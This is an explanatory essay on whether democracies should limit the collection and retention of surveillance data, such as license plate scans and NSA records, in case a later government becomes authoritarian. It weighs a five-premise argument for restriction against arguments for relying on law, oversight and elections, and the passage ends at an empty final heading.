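# Should democracies restrict surveillance data now in case a future government turns totalitarian?

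## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Surveillance data means records about identifiable people that a state collects or can obtain, whatever their original purpose. Tax files, phone records, health registers and camera images all qualify, and democratic governments hold a great deal of such data. People have debated whether democracies should restrict it now, in case a future government turns totalitarian, since at least the 1970s, when US senators learned how much American intelligence agencies could overhear. The question comes up again with most new recording technologies. In many American cities, the current example is cameras that read number plates.

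### A city that reads number plates

Suppose a city's police use automated license plate readers, which are cameras on light poles and patrol cars that photograph every passing plate. Software reads the plate number from each image and stores it with the date, time and place. It also checks the number against a "hot list" of vehicles the police want, such as stolen cars, and alerts officers to a match. The system keeps every scan, whether or not it matched, so officers can later look up which cars passed a given corner on a given night, or where one car has been.

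Suppose the city keeps its scans for two years. Today detectives search the archive for stolen cars and suspects. A later government could search the same archive for every car that passed a protest, a clinic or a mosque, and match the plates to their owners. The archive would be part of that government's inherited records, meaning data gathered under one government and available to the next.

The city is invented, but its details are typical. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) examined four police and sheriff's departments. Sacramento and Marin counties kept scans for two years, Fresno for one, and Los Angeles for at least five. Los Angeles held 320 million images, and 99.9 percent of them showed vehicles that were not on a hot list when scanned. In choosing how long to keep scans, none of the four departments had considered how useful old ones were to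 investigators. Staff at three of them typically searched for images no more than six months old.

The cameras have spread widely since then. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital-rights group, reports that more than 5,000 police departments in 49 states use cameras from a single company, Flock Safety. Departments pool their scans across cities and states, and officers often search them without a warrant.

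Some of those searches already concern protests. The Record's *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds* describes an EFF analysis of ten months of searches, in which more than 50 federal, state and local agencies ran searches connected with protests, including the "No Kings" demonstrations of 2025. EFF notes that a few officers were looking into threats against demonstrators, including one in Arizona who logged three searches under "no kings rock threat". Many others entered a word like "protest" and named no crime. The searches are good evidence that police can easily use plate data this way, but weaker evidence of what the officers meant to do with the results.

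Cities are now deciding whether to keep these systems. Campaigners at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) keep a list of places that have ended their contracts, including Flagstaff, Santa Cruz and Mountain View. In August 2026 Flock Safety began recommending that its customers keep scans for only seven days, according to *Flock Safety Unveils New Privacy, Audit Controls for ALPR System* (2026). Keeping scans for two years is therefore a choice that a city can revise.

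### Collection, storage, access and use

License plate data passes through four stages. In collection, a camera reads the plate. In storage, the system keeps the reading. Access is the ability of a person or agency to search the stored readings, and use is what they do with the results. Lawmakers can intervene at any stage. Collection limits restrict what agencies gather, retention limits restrict how long they keep it, and use limits restrict what they may do with it.

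People who argue about surveillance are often talking about different stages of it. A police chief who insists that officers look only at suspects and a resident who complains that the city is tracking everyone may both be right about the same cameras, because the chief is describing use and the resident is describing collection and storage.

Access gets the least attention, and in California it was poorly controlled. About 13,000 people in the Los Angeles Police Department could reach the license plate data, and Sacramento shared its images with more than a thousand other entities across the country. The California State Auditor found that none of the four departments had audited its staff's searches, so none could have known whether anyone was breaking its rules on use. Access is also where function creep happens, when data is used for purposes other than the one that justified collecting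 it. For example, a city might buy cameras to find stolen cars, and years later an officer might search the data for the date of a demonstration.

How easily a new government can undo a limit depends on the stage the limit applies to. Nobody can search a scan that the city never made or has already deleted, but whoever is in charge at the time decides who can access the remaining scans and how they are used.

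### Capability, rules and architecture

People in this debate also tend to confuse capability, rules and architecture. Capability is what a state is technically able to find out, whether or not it does so. Rules are the laws, procedures and oversight that govern when officials may use a capability. Architecture is how a system is built, including what it stores, who holds the data and whose cooperation an official needs to search it.

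Suppose two cities let police search license plate data only when investigating a serious crime. One deletes every unmatched scan within an hour, and the other keeps everything for two years. Residents may notice no difference as long as both police forces obey the rule. But when a new mayor repeals it, police will have an hour of traffic to search in the first city and two years of it in the second.

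The new mayor can also undo the architecture by switching off the deletion, and two years later the first city will have caught up. The design still gave the city a two-year delay, during which residents who knew about the change could drive differently or stay at home. How much such a delay matters depends on replaceability, or how quickly a new regime could build for itself what it did not inherit. Plate scans could be replaced in months or years if the cameras are already installed. Other records would take far longer to replace, and some, such as photographs of a past march, could not be recreated at all.

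The design of a surveillance system can also expand what an agency is able to collect without any change in the law. *The NSA Is Building the Country's Biggest Spy Center* (Bamford, 2012) reports an example from William Binney, a mathematician who had done much to automate eavesdropping at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. Binney said the agency could have placed its taps at the coastal stations where undersea cables come ashore, which would have limited it to international traffic, all that the law then allowed. Instead, he said, it put them in switching buildings inside the country, which also carry most domestic traffic, and so gained access to Americans' calls to each other.

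### Kinds of surveillance and kinds of regime

Mass surveillance means collecting data on a whole population or a large group without prior suspicion of each person, while targeted surveillance starts from suspicion of a particular person. In *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, Schneier and Cohn (2026) give a wiretap on one individual as an example of targeted surveillance and the bulk collection of telephone metadata (records of who called whom and when) as an example of mass surveillance. License plate readers do some of both. Checking a passing car against a hot list is close to targeted surveillance, although the camera has to read every plate to do it. Keeping the scans that don't match is mass surveillance.

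Companies collect much of this data. Schneier and Cohn argue that governments get most of their mass surveillance data through companies, and they cite congressional testimony in which FBI director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau buys information on Americans from data brokers. A definition limited to what the state itself gathers would exclude data obtained this way.

An authoritarian regime is one that voters cannot remove through fair elections. In Belarus, for example, Alexander Lukashenko won a competitive vote in 1994 and has not allowed one since. A totalitarian regime also tries to control private life and belief, as Stalin's Soviet Union did when it closed churches and sent people to labour camps for telling jokes. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and civil liberties by an elected government. The usual example is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's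 party won a free election in 2010 and then used its two-thirds majority to write a new constitution and redraw the electoral districts.

Surveillance data can do harm well short of totalitarianism, the case people usually ask about. A government that gradually erodes democracy also keeps the police force, the databases and most of the laws it inherited, and it may be hard to say when the country stopped being a democracy. That is a problem for any plan to delete the records once the danger is clear.

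### The warnings of Church, Schneier, Binney and Snowden

The best-known statement of the worry came from Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat who chaired a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies. On 17 August 1975 he said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the country's power to intercept messages "at any time could be turned around on the American people". If a dictator ever took charge, he said, the government could use that power "to impose total tyranny", because it could learn of any attempt to organise resistance, however private.

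Church was drawing on evidence. In October he opened the first public hearing on the NSA with remarks printed in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976). The agency had been monitoring the overseas communications of certain US citizens. The monitoring began well before the Huston plan, a Nixon-era proposal for domestic spying, and continued after the White House revoked that plan. In the terms used above, the NSA had enormous capability and few rules, since no statute defined what it was allowed to do.

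Church proposed rules as the remedy, though people tend to quote only his warning. He called the value of the NSA's work "inestimable" and did not propose to dismantle it. He wanted the agencies to operate within the law and under proper supervision. The committee's vice chairman, the Texas Republican John Tower, would not go even that far in public. He said that the NSA was "the wrong target" and that the reasons officials had put names on a watch list mattered more than what the agency did once it had its orders. He added that the investigation had found only two major abuses in 23 years, both of which had ended.

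Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, shifted the argument from how to supervise surveillance to whether to build the technology for it. In his book *Secrets and Lies* (2000), he called it "poor civic hygiene" to put in place any technology that might one day make a police state easier to bring about. He was writing about a national registry of encryption keys, as Huffman (2015) points out in *Quote of the day* before applying the line to gun registries as well. The worry has never been confined to one political camp. One of Huffman's readers objected that "people make police states", which is more or less Tower's point.

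Schneier kept coming back to the idea, and Higgins, in *Bad civic hygiene*, traces a later version of the line through essays on the use of census data in the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, on Chinese internet filters and on a US proposal for back doors in encryption. Higgins thinks the metaphor apt because hygiene is a habit that people keep up without a law to compel them. They also keep it up without working out the odds of infection each time. A sceptic will object that washing one's hands takes almost no effort, whereas doing without a plate archive may leave some crimes unsolved.

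By 2012 the language had become more urgent. Binney, who had left the NSA in late 2001 over its warrantless wiretapping, held his thumb and forefinger close together and told Bamford that the country was that far from a "turnkey totalitarian state". A turnkey system is one that the supplier hands over ready to run, so the phrase suggests that the surveillance system was already complete and needed only someone willing to use it. Binney had helped design the infrastructure and knew it well, but he relied on contacts inside the agency for what it did after he left, so his estimates of scale deserve more caution.

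Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor who leaked a large set of NSA documents, used the same image in June 2013. In Rap Genius' *Interview On NSA Whistleblowing (Full Transcript)*, he says that "the only thing that restricts the activities of the surveillance state is policy", and that one day "a new leader will be elected, they'll flip the switch", resulting in "turnkey tyranny". That leader wins an election, so his scenario is closer to backsliding than to a coup. He also argued that storage matters more than watching, because once someone falls under suspicion, even through a wrong call, officials have a reason to "go back in time" through years of that person's records. *Edward Snowden* (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013) reports that he called the NSA's activities "an existential threat to democracy" when speaking to the newspaper that published his documents.

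Snowden feared that nothing would change, but Schneier and Cohn recount that in 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the government's legal basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and that Congress ended the indiscriminate collection later that year. The government had confirmed the programme only after his leak. Either side of the debate can cite the episode, because the court and Congress did act, but only on a secret that he had broken the law to reveal.

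People still voice this worry, often in Binney's words. EFF's membership appeal *Shut Down Turnkey Totalitarianism* (2026) warns that whoever holds power can use the whole surveillance apparatus. Critics reply that elections, courts and law decide whether a country becomes a tyranny, and that a regime that had overcome all of them would soon build whatever surveillance it had not inherited. They add that restrictions would definitely do harm in the meantime, because the same data helps catch criminals, stop attacks and protect public health.

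## The case for restricting surveillance data now

Church, Binney and Snowden each stated their worry in a sentence or two. The full argument has five premises, and someone can accept four of them and still have good reason to reject the conclusion.

1. A democracy may come under a government that abuses power.
2. Data and systems outlast the government that built them.
3. Rules on their use will not hold against such a government.
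4. Inherited records would make its repression worse than it would otherwise be.
5. Avoiding that is worth more than the benefits given up.

If all five premises are true, a democracy should restrict surveillance data now, while it still has a government willing to do so. Premise 3 implies that rules about use can't be relied on, so the restrictions that follow most directly are limits on collecting and keeping data.

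### Why the argument needs all five premises

Premise 1 says only that a bad government may come, and that government need not be totalitarian. Ferguson (2021), an American law professor, writes about "lawful, but oppressive" government in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, a study of police technology. One of his examples is the American South after slavery, where police enforced the Black Codes, laws that restricted the movement of freed people. A government can oppress part of its population while the rest notice very little. The argument still needs the premise, because if no such government could ever come, the invented city could go on keeping its plate scans for two years, and deleting them would leave some car thefts unsolved without any benefit.

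Premise 2 is false for data that is deleted before anyone can inherit it, such as plate scans that a city erases within days. A last-minute purge would also make it false, but when a democracy is backsliding, it is seldom obvious when the last minute is. Old data can also become dangerous when the law changes. In Mother Jones' *How Your Data Is Powering Trump's Surveillance State* (2026), Ferguson gives the example of women seeking abortions in states that are trying to criminalise them. A harmless scan from outside a clinic may become incriminating a year later.

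Without premise 3, the city could keep the whole archive, require a warrant for every search, and rely on that requirement to protect protesters after a change of government. Detectives would lose almost nothing. People who think such rules would survive have no reason to want less data, though they may want better rules.

Premise 4 compares two versions of the same bad government, one with the archive and one without. It can be false even when the government is dreadful, because a regime that could rebuild the archive in a month, or that relied on neighbours denouncing each other, might persecute people just as effectively without the city's scans.

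Premise 5 weighs that danger against the benefits of the data, which the other four premises leave out. It also has to account for how the danger shrinks at each step. Suppose a bad government takes over, and there is then an 80 percent chance each that the archive still exists, that the rules fail, and that the scans make repression worse. If those chances are independent, all three happen only about half the time.

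The argument must also be about the same kind of government throughout. An ordinary bad mayor is enough to defend premise 1, but such a mayor may well obey a court, so premise 3 needs someone more like Stalin. A Stalin could soon build whatever he had not inherited, which weakens premise 4. The argument is strongest for a government in between, one that can ignore a court order about license plate data but would need years to collect the data again. That sounds more like democratic backsliding than a totalitarian takeover.

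### Planning for the worst possible leader

American lawyers have reasoned this way for a long time. British customs officers in the colonies carried general warrants, which let them search almost anywhere for almost anything, and Ferguson describes how anger at those searches led to the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The people who demanded it were limiting their own new government, whose later leaders they could not know. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* identifies two schools of thought about the amendment. The more influential one sees its purpose as protecting privacy, and the other emphasises its role in preventing authoritarian government.

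Ferguson draws on that history to propose a test for new police technology. He criticizes three common attitudes: trusting the police, treating every new device as a trap that will deepen existing injustice, and relying on technocratic rules such as audits. He proposes that lawmakers assume officials will abuse the power a technology gives them and design limits accordingly. The publicity for his interview on the podcast Back in America describes the test as designing privacy protections for the worst possible leader.

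Ferguson's test would allow some of the technology, provided that legislatures, courts, local communities and individuals with enforceable rights can all check how police use it. He accepts premise 1 and shares the distrust behind premise 3, but he thinks that enough overlapping checks could hold. They probably could against one lawless police department, though they are less reassuring against a government that already controls the courts and the legislature, the kind Snowden and Binney feared.

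### Königs and the perfectly benign surveillance state

It is hard to say what is wrong with mass surveillance by a democracy. Königs (2022) points out in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* that most surveillance is now automated, and that people look at only a small proportion of the data collected. The usual purposes, such as stopping terrorism or containing a virus, seem innocuous. He cites one philosopher who thinks the state should watch everybody "at all times and in all places", and others who think the risk of biological or nuclear attack justifies extensive surveillance.

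Königs separates three things a critic might object to: that governments collect people's data, that someone may gain access to it, and that governments may use it for bad purposes. He then asks whether each would be objectionable on its own.

Königs tests whether collecting data is objectionable in itself by imagining a perfectly benign surveillance state. It records its citizens on a large scale, but no official can look at the data illicitly and no hacker can expose it. It enforces its laws legitimately and justly, and its checks and balances are so strong that nobody could ever turn the system to worse purposes. Königs concludes that objecting to such a state would be "quite irrational", since its citizens would gain security with no obvious downside. He admits that the idea makes him uneasy too, but attributes this to experience, since no real surveillance system comes with these guarantees.

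Some theorists will reply that the benign state has already taken its citizens' privacy. Whether it has depends on how privacy is defined. On one account, people have privacy as long as they control who can access their personal information, and the benign state has removed that control. On another, they lose privacy only when somebody actually looks at the information. The philosopher Kevin Macnish supports the second account with the case of a woman who leaves her diary in a coffee shop. A stranger keeps it for half an hour and returns it unopened. She lost control of the diary, but it seems odd to say she lost privacy.

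Königs does not choose between the two kinds of privacy, which he calls "control privacy" and "access privacy". He argues that losing control privacy matters only because of what may happen to people as a result, so he sees no reason to object to collecting data that nobody will ever read or misuse. The case for restricting now therefore depends heavily on the facts. In effect, premises 1 and 3 cannot both be true in the benign state. If a real country comes close to that state, then on his view a critic of its surveillance cannot argue that collecting data is wrong anyway.

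Königs thinks access to the data is different, because officials who read someone's letters harm that person even if the officials are perfectly virtuous and can never tell anyone. He concedes that this is an appeal to intuition. As evidence that the risk is real, he cites reports of NSA employees who spied on their partners and security breaches that exposed the data of 50 million Turks and 223 million Brazilians. But he argues that people look at much less of the data than they did in the old surveillance states, so access cannot fully explain why mass surveillance horrifies so many critics.

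He finds a better explanation in use. Governments use surveillance to enforce laws, and they sometimes have no moral right to enforce them. Königs gives three reasons for thinking that this could happen in an established democracy:

- The democracy may decay, and a later government may use the existing data and infrastructure to enforce illegitimate laws or to persecute dissidents.
- Some punishments are too cruel for any majority to authorise. Boiling tax evaders in oil would be one, and he thinks that imprisoning people for nonviolent crimes is inhumane enough to raise the same doubt.
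- Existing democracies already fall short of the standards that leading theories set for them, such as giving every citizen an equal share of control over the government.

Of the three reasons to restrict surveillance data now, only the risk of democratic decay depends on what a future government does. The other two would apply even if democracy stayed healthy.

His discussion of decay is brief and has no historical examples, but it includes most of the five premises. He asserts premise 1 outright and says the risk is "more palpable than ever". He assumes premises 2 and 3, that the data will still exist and that a later government will be able to use it. He addresses premise 4 in a footnote, where he says that rulers can establish a tyranny more easily if they already know their subjects' political views.

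Another of his footnotes counts somewhat against premise 4. It cites estimates that after Stalin's death the KGB forced 30 to 60 percent of the Soviet population to inform for it, and that about one in thirty East Germans was an informer. Nazi Germany may have depended more on denunciations than on surveillance. A regime that can recruit on that scale needs old records less, although it could still use them to decide where to start.

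Königs does not go as far as premise 5. He calls his objections "pro tanto", meaning that they count against surveillance but other considerations may outweigh them. Anyone who used them to demand an end to all government surveillance, perhaps by appeal to the precautionary principle (roughly, that people should guard against grave dangers before they can prove them), would be ignoring the benefits of surveillance. He doubts that a general verdict is possible, because each technique has its own drawbacks and benefits. A city council that accepted everything in his paper would still have to decide how long to keep its plate scans.

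### Does collecting the data wrong people in itself?

Republican political philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) think that people can lose their freedom even when nobody interferes with them. Their usual example is a slave whose master is kind, or too busy to give orders. The slave may do as he likes, but he is not free because the master could stop him at any moment. Sorell's *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination* uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which one agent dominates another if it can interfere, with impunity, in certain choices the other makes. A government with a large archive seems to have that kind of power over everyone whose data it holds, even if it never runs a search.

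Whether a republican should object to the benign state depends on why its citizens are safe. If they are safe only because their rulers are decent, they are much like the slave with the kind master. But Königs stipulates checks that make misuse impossible, so nobody in that state can interfere with impunity. Stahl (2016) similarly argues in *Indiscriminate mass surveillance and the public sphere* that surveillance in real states never produces domination on its own, because constitutional rights can prevent a government from acting on what it knows. If those rights are missing, their absence, rather than the surveillance, leaves people dominated.

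Republican theory therefore gives no reason to object to collection where the checks are perfect. No real country has perfect checks, though, so the objection already applies today. Sorell applies it to the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. He thinks the collection itself was not very intrusive, and he rejects comparisons with the Stasi, the East German secret police. He objects to the secrecy, which kept even elected overseers from doing their job. When the Senate's intelligence committee voted in 2008 on a law that loosened court control of the NSA, very few of its members had received a full briefing on the agency's warrantless wiretapping. Only two of the 535 members of one recent Congress had ever worked for an intelligence service.

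Sorell concludes that the NSA dominated only a tiny fraction of Americans, while the Stasi dominated all East Germans, including members of the ruling party. His estimate for the NSA looks low, because domination, as Pettit defines it, depends on whom the government could interfere with. Officials chose the search terms that determined whose records came up, so someone whose number had never appeared in a search might have appeared in the next one.

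Stahl has a different objection, which is harder for Königs to answer. He starts from TEMPORA, a programme in which the British intelligence agency GCHQ tapped fibre-optic cables and stored everything that passed through them for several days. He assumes for the sake of argument that the government never misuses the data, and notes that people make the same assumption about democratic governments in other matters. He still thinks the programme wrongs citizens as a group.

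Stahl's examples are groups whose members may have no secrets to protect. Activists planning a campaign may need to talk without the government present. Feminist consciousness-raising groups met without men because women spoke to each other differently when men were absent. In each case, the members could talk this way only because they decided who took part. Stahl then draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that governments get their legitimacy from free discussion among citizens, and that citizens must be able to set its terms themselves. Surveillance takes away citizens' control over who is present. Stahl concludes that programmes like TEMPORA are illegitimate in principle, however the government uses what it gathers.

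This argument is harder to apply to a benign state, where hardly anybody is listening. Stahl's examples get much of their force from an uninvited listener, and it is not obvious that a recording no one plays counts as one. Königs could say that the activists would object to a recorder in the corner only because someone might play the tape. But the activists might reasonably want to decide for themselves whether to allow a recorder, and a state that installs one without asking takes that decision away from them, even if it later destroys the tape without playing it.

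So Stahl's objection probably still partly applies even in the benign state, but it covers much less than the five-premise argument. It applies to political discussion and organising, and would justify keeping protests and private messages out of mass surveillance. It gives little reason to delete tax files, health registers or scans of commuters' number plates, all of which a hostile government could use.

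### Abuse, fear and intrusion in the present

Alongside the case for restricting data now, critics often argue that officials already abuse the data, that surveillance already frightens people into silence, and that it invades privacy whoever is in power. These objections don't depend on what a future government does, and each requires different evidence and remedies.

Investigators can document present abuse. An audit of search logs can show whether officers are looking up protesters, and a court, a new police chief or the next election may be able to stop them. But an audit that finds nothing gives a city little evidence about what a later government would do with the same archive. The arguments from present and future abuse overlap when abuse is already widespread. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, told Hendrix (2025), in *Daniel Solove on Privacy, Technology,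 and the Rule of Law*, that the United States probably had its most authoritarian government ever and that it was already using personal data "to round people up". If he is right, premise 1 has come true. Premise 4 would still need evidence of how much less the government could have done without the records it inherited.

The objection about fear, which lawyers call a chilling effect, is that people who expect the state to record them hold back from speaking, reading or marching. Königs argues in another footnote that people who think a later government may misuse their data change their behaviour today, so the risk restricts their freedom even if that government never comes. This harm depends on what people believe, so a dummy camera may keep people away from a march, while a secret archive frightens nobody, however dangerous it is. Reassurance can therefore reduce the fear without reducing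 the danger. But where the fear exists, it strengthens premise 5, because deleting the data then does some good straight away.

Königs accepts the privacy objection to access, that it is bad for officials to read people's personal information even if they do nothing with it. A city could largely meet this objection by having software search the scans and showing officers only the matches. Residents would have more privacy, but the archive would be just as useful to the next government.

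### Solove's legal version

In *Privacy in Authoritarian Times*, a January law review article, Solove (2026) argues that lawmakers must greatly strengthen privacy protection because authoritarianism is resurgent in the United States and much of the world. He lists what judges and legislators should do to guard against future governments. On premise 1, he says federal and state governments are already using personal data against immigrants, people who seek or provide abortions, and critics.

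Solove extends premise 2 to companies. Thousands of them have compiled dossiers on everyone as part of what he and others call surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting personal data and profiting from it. The government can easily obtain these dossiers, so a new regime would in effect inherit them too. Solove insists that protecting people from authoritarian surveillance is impossible without also regulating what companies collect.

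Solove's version of premise 3 is also stronger than the usual one, in which a bad government breaks or repeals the rules, because there are hardly any rules protecting much of this data. GW Law's *Protecting Privacy to Combat Authoritarianism* (2025) explains that under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, people who voluntarily give information to a company lose any reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The government can therefore ask the company for it without a warrant. Solove does not expect companies to refuse. In a *Boston Globe* article that he reposted on TeachPrivacy (2024), he recalls that many firms supplied the Nazis with technology and information, and that after the 11 September 2001 attacks American companies gave the government data even when their own privacy policies forbade it.

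According to his own summary, TeachPrivacy's *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* (2026), lower federal courts have some room to strengthen constitutional protections, and state judges can interpret their own constitutions more generously than the Supreme Court interprets the federal one. State legislatures can regulate data brokers and reduce the amount of data that an authoritarian regime could obtain. Data minimisation laws reduce it by limiting what companies collect and how long they keep it. Of the remedies he proposes, these laws fit the five-premise argument best, whereas the warrant requirements he also favours would help only as long as a government obeyed them.

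Solove concedes that state laws limiting government access to data can stop other states but not the federal government. He hopes that if a few large states pass strict laws, many companies will follow them everywhere to avoid running a different system in each state.

On premise 5, he thinks people exaggerate the burden of regulation. He told Hendrix that car makers once called safety rules impossible and then built safer cars, and that good privacy law would likewise lead companies to make less intrusive products. This is persuasive for an app that collects more data than it needs, but less so for the police, because a detective cannot use a scan that the city deleted last year, however well the system is designed.

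## The case for relying on law and elections

Someone who wants to keep the plate scans can agree that a bad government would misuse them. The disagreement is about what protects people from such a government. At its strongest, the opposing argument has three premises:

- A capability harms people only when officials use it.
- In a free country, law, oversight and voters control how officials use their powers.
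- A free country already relies on these controls for powers more dangerous than any database, such as armed police and air strikes.

If law, oversight and voters can keep a government from abusing surveillance data, a democracy that worries about surveillance should improve its rules rather than delete the data. Deletion would give up the data's everyday benefits and would hardly hinder a tyrant, who could build a surveillance system anyway. The case for restricting data now rests on the opposite claim, that rules will not hold against a bad government. Much of the debate is about which claim is right, and for what sort of government.

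### Wittes and the battering ram

In June 2014, a year after Snowden's leak, Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, published an exchange on what Americans had learned from it. Cato fellow Julian Sanchez ended the lead essay by comparing the NSA's systems to biological weapons. He wrote that what matters with such things is whether misuse would be so bad that it would then be too late to do much about it, not whether people are satisfied with how they are used now.

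Benjamin Wittes, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, replied in *Legal Safeguards, Not Disarmament* (2014) that he was "remarkably confident" the police weren't about to raid his house, though he had no way of knowing. They had the battering rams to do it, and governments had a history of abusing the power to search. He was confident because the law forbade a raid without probable cause and oversight made the police follow the law. He had the same confidence that the NSA wasn't spying on him, although he called its capabilities, in the wrong hands, "the tools of a police state".

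Wittes thought the comparison with biological weapons failed because governments can plausibly ban those, but none will give up spying on the internet while others attack it every day. He thought air strikes were a better comparison, since they are dangerous and the United States allows them under rules. He argued that if Sanchez wanted the NSA never to break into routers or weaken encryption, he was proposing unilateral disarmament. Otherwise, Sanchez had to say what rules should determine when the NSA could do so.

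The battering ram is a good example of a dangerous power that every new government inherits, and hardly anyone would abolish the police because of it. But a raid is hard to hide. If police broke down Wittes's door, he would know within seconds that the rules had failed, and his neighbours and lawyer would soon know too, whereas he might never learn of a search of his records. Police also need a team of officers to raid each house and find only what is there that day, while an archive of licence plate records can show where the owner was two years ago.

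Sanchez had made the point about cost in his lead essay. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director who spied on Martin Luther King, had to spend time and money on every new bug. A modern system can add thousands of targets almost immediately. Sanchez thought that changing a few lines of code could switch a system from reading the email of people who visit jihadist websites to reading the email of Americans on Tea Party or Occupy forums.

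### What it would take to turn the NSA inward

Carrie Cordero, a Georgetown professor, answered that it would take far more than a few lines of code. Her example was Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It lets the NSA obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, and the agency also picks up messages Americans send them.

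Cordero described the controls. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the topics on which the NSA may collect intelligence. They submit the certifications, along with the agency's procedures for choosing targets and handling information about Americans, to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret. The court reviews these every year, and the government must fix any procedure that the court rejects. At least every 90 days, lawyers and civil liberties officials from outside the NSA check its targeting decisions. Twice a year they report the results to the court and Congress.

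She concluded that turning all this against domestic critics would take either a conspiracy "of the highest order" or complete incompetence by everyone involved, from analysts to judges. She also cited the only compliance report that the government had declassified, which covered six months of 2012 and put the NSA's error rate under Section 702 at 0.49 percent. Excluding incidents that were only late reports, the rate was between 0.15 and 0.25 percent. She cautioned that a technical fault in collection may matter much more than a clerical slip, and that the quality of the checking depends on how many people do it and how good they are.

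Her figures are good evidence that the rules governed what the NSA did in 2012, when the agency was trying to comply and its supervisors wanted it to, but poor evidence that the rules would restrain a government that wanted the agency to break them. The president appoints the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, who approve both the certifications and the compliance reports.

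The error rate also does not cover what other agencies do with the data. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, reports widespread violations of the rules, including FBI searches of the data in recent years for the communications of members of Congress, journalists, more than 19,000 donors to congressional campaigns and tens of thousands of protesters.

Marcy Wheeler, an independent journalist in the same exchange, argued that the controls cover only some of the spying. The NSA had tapped Google's and Yahoo's fibre-optic cables overseas, although Section 702 already gave it a legal way to get the companies' data at home. Collection abroad comes under an executive order, and the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee had admitted that her committee received fewer reports on it. Cordero replied that the government had applied the 2008 law as it had publicly described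 it, and that collection abroad had gone on for decades. They could both be right, because the NSA can obey the statute and still get similar data by collecting it abroad.

### Two readings of a court's rebuke

The court's oversight had already failed once, in the programme that collected Americans' phone records. The court had let the NSA hold the records on condition that it followed strict rules for searching them. In 2009, three years after the programme began, officials admitted that it had never worked as they had described. The court found that the NSA had "frequently and systematically violated" the rules. Sanchez concluded that overseers learn of violations only when the NSA reports them, sometimes years late.

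Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, sees the same events as a success. His lecture *The Rule of Law in Secret* begins with how little law used to govern surveillance. In 1975 the NSA's deputy director told the Church Committee that in planning domestic surveillance, legality "never entered into the discussion". Goldsmith estimates that by the time of Snowden's leak, several hundred officials spent all or most of their time making sure the agency obeyed the law.

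On his account, the government found the violations of 2009 itself and reported them. The judge suspected that officials had misled him and cut back the NSA's discretion until it improved, and the agency set up a compliance office as a result. In 2011 another judge rebuked the agency for mishandling Americans' data under Section 702, and a month later declared himself satisfied with its changes. Nobody involved had reason to expect that the public would ever find out. Geoffrey Stone, a well-known civil libertarian who sat on the White House panel that examined the NSA after the leak, was similarly impressed. *Geoffrey Stone on Snowden* (Budiansky, 2016) quotes him as saying that his initial assumption that the agency had "run amok" was "completely wrong".

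Goldsmith and Stone make a strong case that NSA staff meant to follow the rules. But honest people still broke them for three years, and the court found out only because officials reported themselves. A government that intended abuse would not report it. Despite Stone's good opinion of the agency, his panel recommended that the government stop storing the phone records itself.

Goldsmith also concedes that the phone records programme was a failure of the rule of law. The statute let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and the court accepted in secret that nearly every American's call records were relevant. Nobody could have guessed this from reading the law. He would require the government to publish its main legal interpretations, at least for surveillance at home. This matters for the institutional argument because voters cannot control a programme if they don't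 know the law allows it.

### Rules in a panic

Sanchez replied to Wittes on 5 July in *Rules and Architectures* (2014). He accepted the distinction between capabilities and rules, but preferred to talk about "architectures". He wrote that people could perhaps take Wittes's advice if they were sure that good rules would stay in force and that officials would follow them far into the future. He didn't think people could be sure of this, because rules change much faster than architectures in a panic.

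His main evidence was what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress loosened the surveillance laws, but President George W. Bush considered even the looser laws too restrictive and secretly ordered the NSA to conduct surveillance without the court orders that FISA required. Only a handful of officials knew the legal theory behind the order, and the government later dropped that theory as indefensible.

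According to Balkin (2008), in *The Constitution in the National Surveillance State*, the *New York Times* revealed the programme late in 2005, and in January 2007 the administration said it would put the programme under the surveillance court. Congress temporarily widened the president's powers that year. In 2008 it widened them again, for longer, in the law that contains Section 702. That law also protected phone companies from legal liability for having helped with the programme.

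Defenders of institutions can point out that the press exposed the programme, Congress legislated, Bush left office on time and no tyranny followed. But the rules had failed for four years under an ordinary elected president, and Congress repaired them largely by permitting much of what he had done. Rules can therefore fail without a totalitarian ruler, which supports the third premise of the case for restricting now. The episode also shows a weakness in relying on elections, since Americans voted in 2004 without knowing that the programme existed.

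Sanchez's other example comes from a report by Vodafone, the telephone company. In most countries, an official who wants to tap a phone gets a warrant and takes it to the company, whose lawyers review it and whose technicians connect the tap. Vodafone disclosed that in six countries the government had direct access to its network and could connect taps itself. The law in those countries may also require a warrant, but nobody outside the government sees whether officials had one, and only the government holds any records that might show it.

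Involving a company is a check on surveillance, though the post-2001 programme shows it can be a slow one. American phone companies at first followed the president's orders and only later insisted on court orders. Sanchez thinks the surveillance would have continued outside the court for far longer if the NSA had never needed the companies.

He also challenged Wittes's confidence that nobody was watching him. He said that he and Wittes were both comfortable Washington policy writers, and that a peaceful Pakistani-American who protests against targeted killings might feel much less sure. This objection applies to elections as well as courts, because a small, unpopular group can't vote out a government that the majority likes.

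### How much they agreed on

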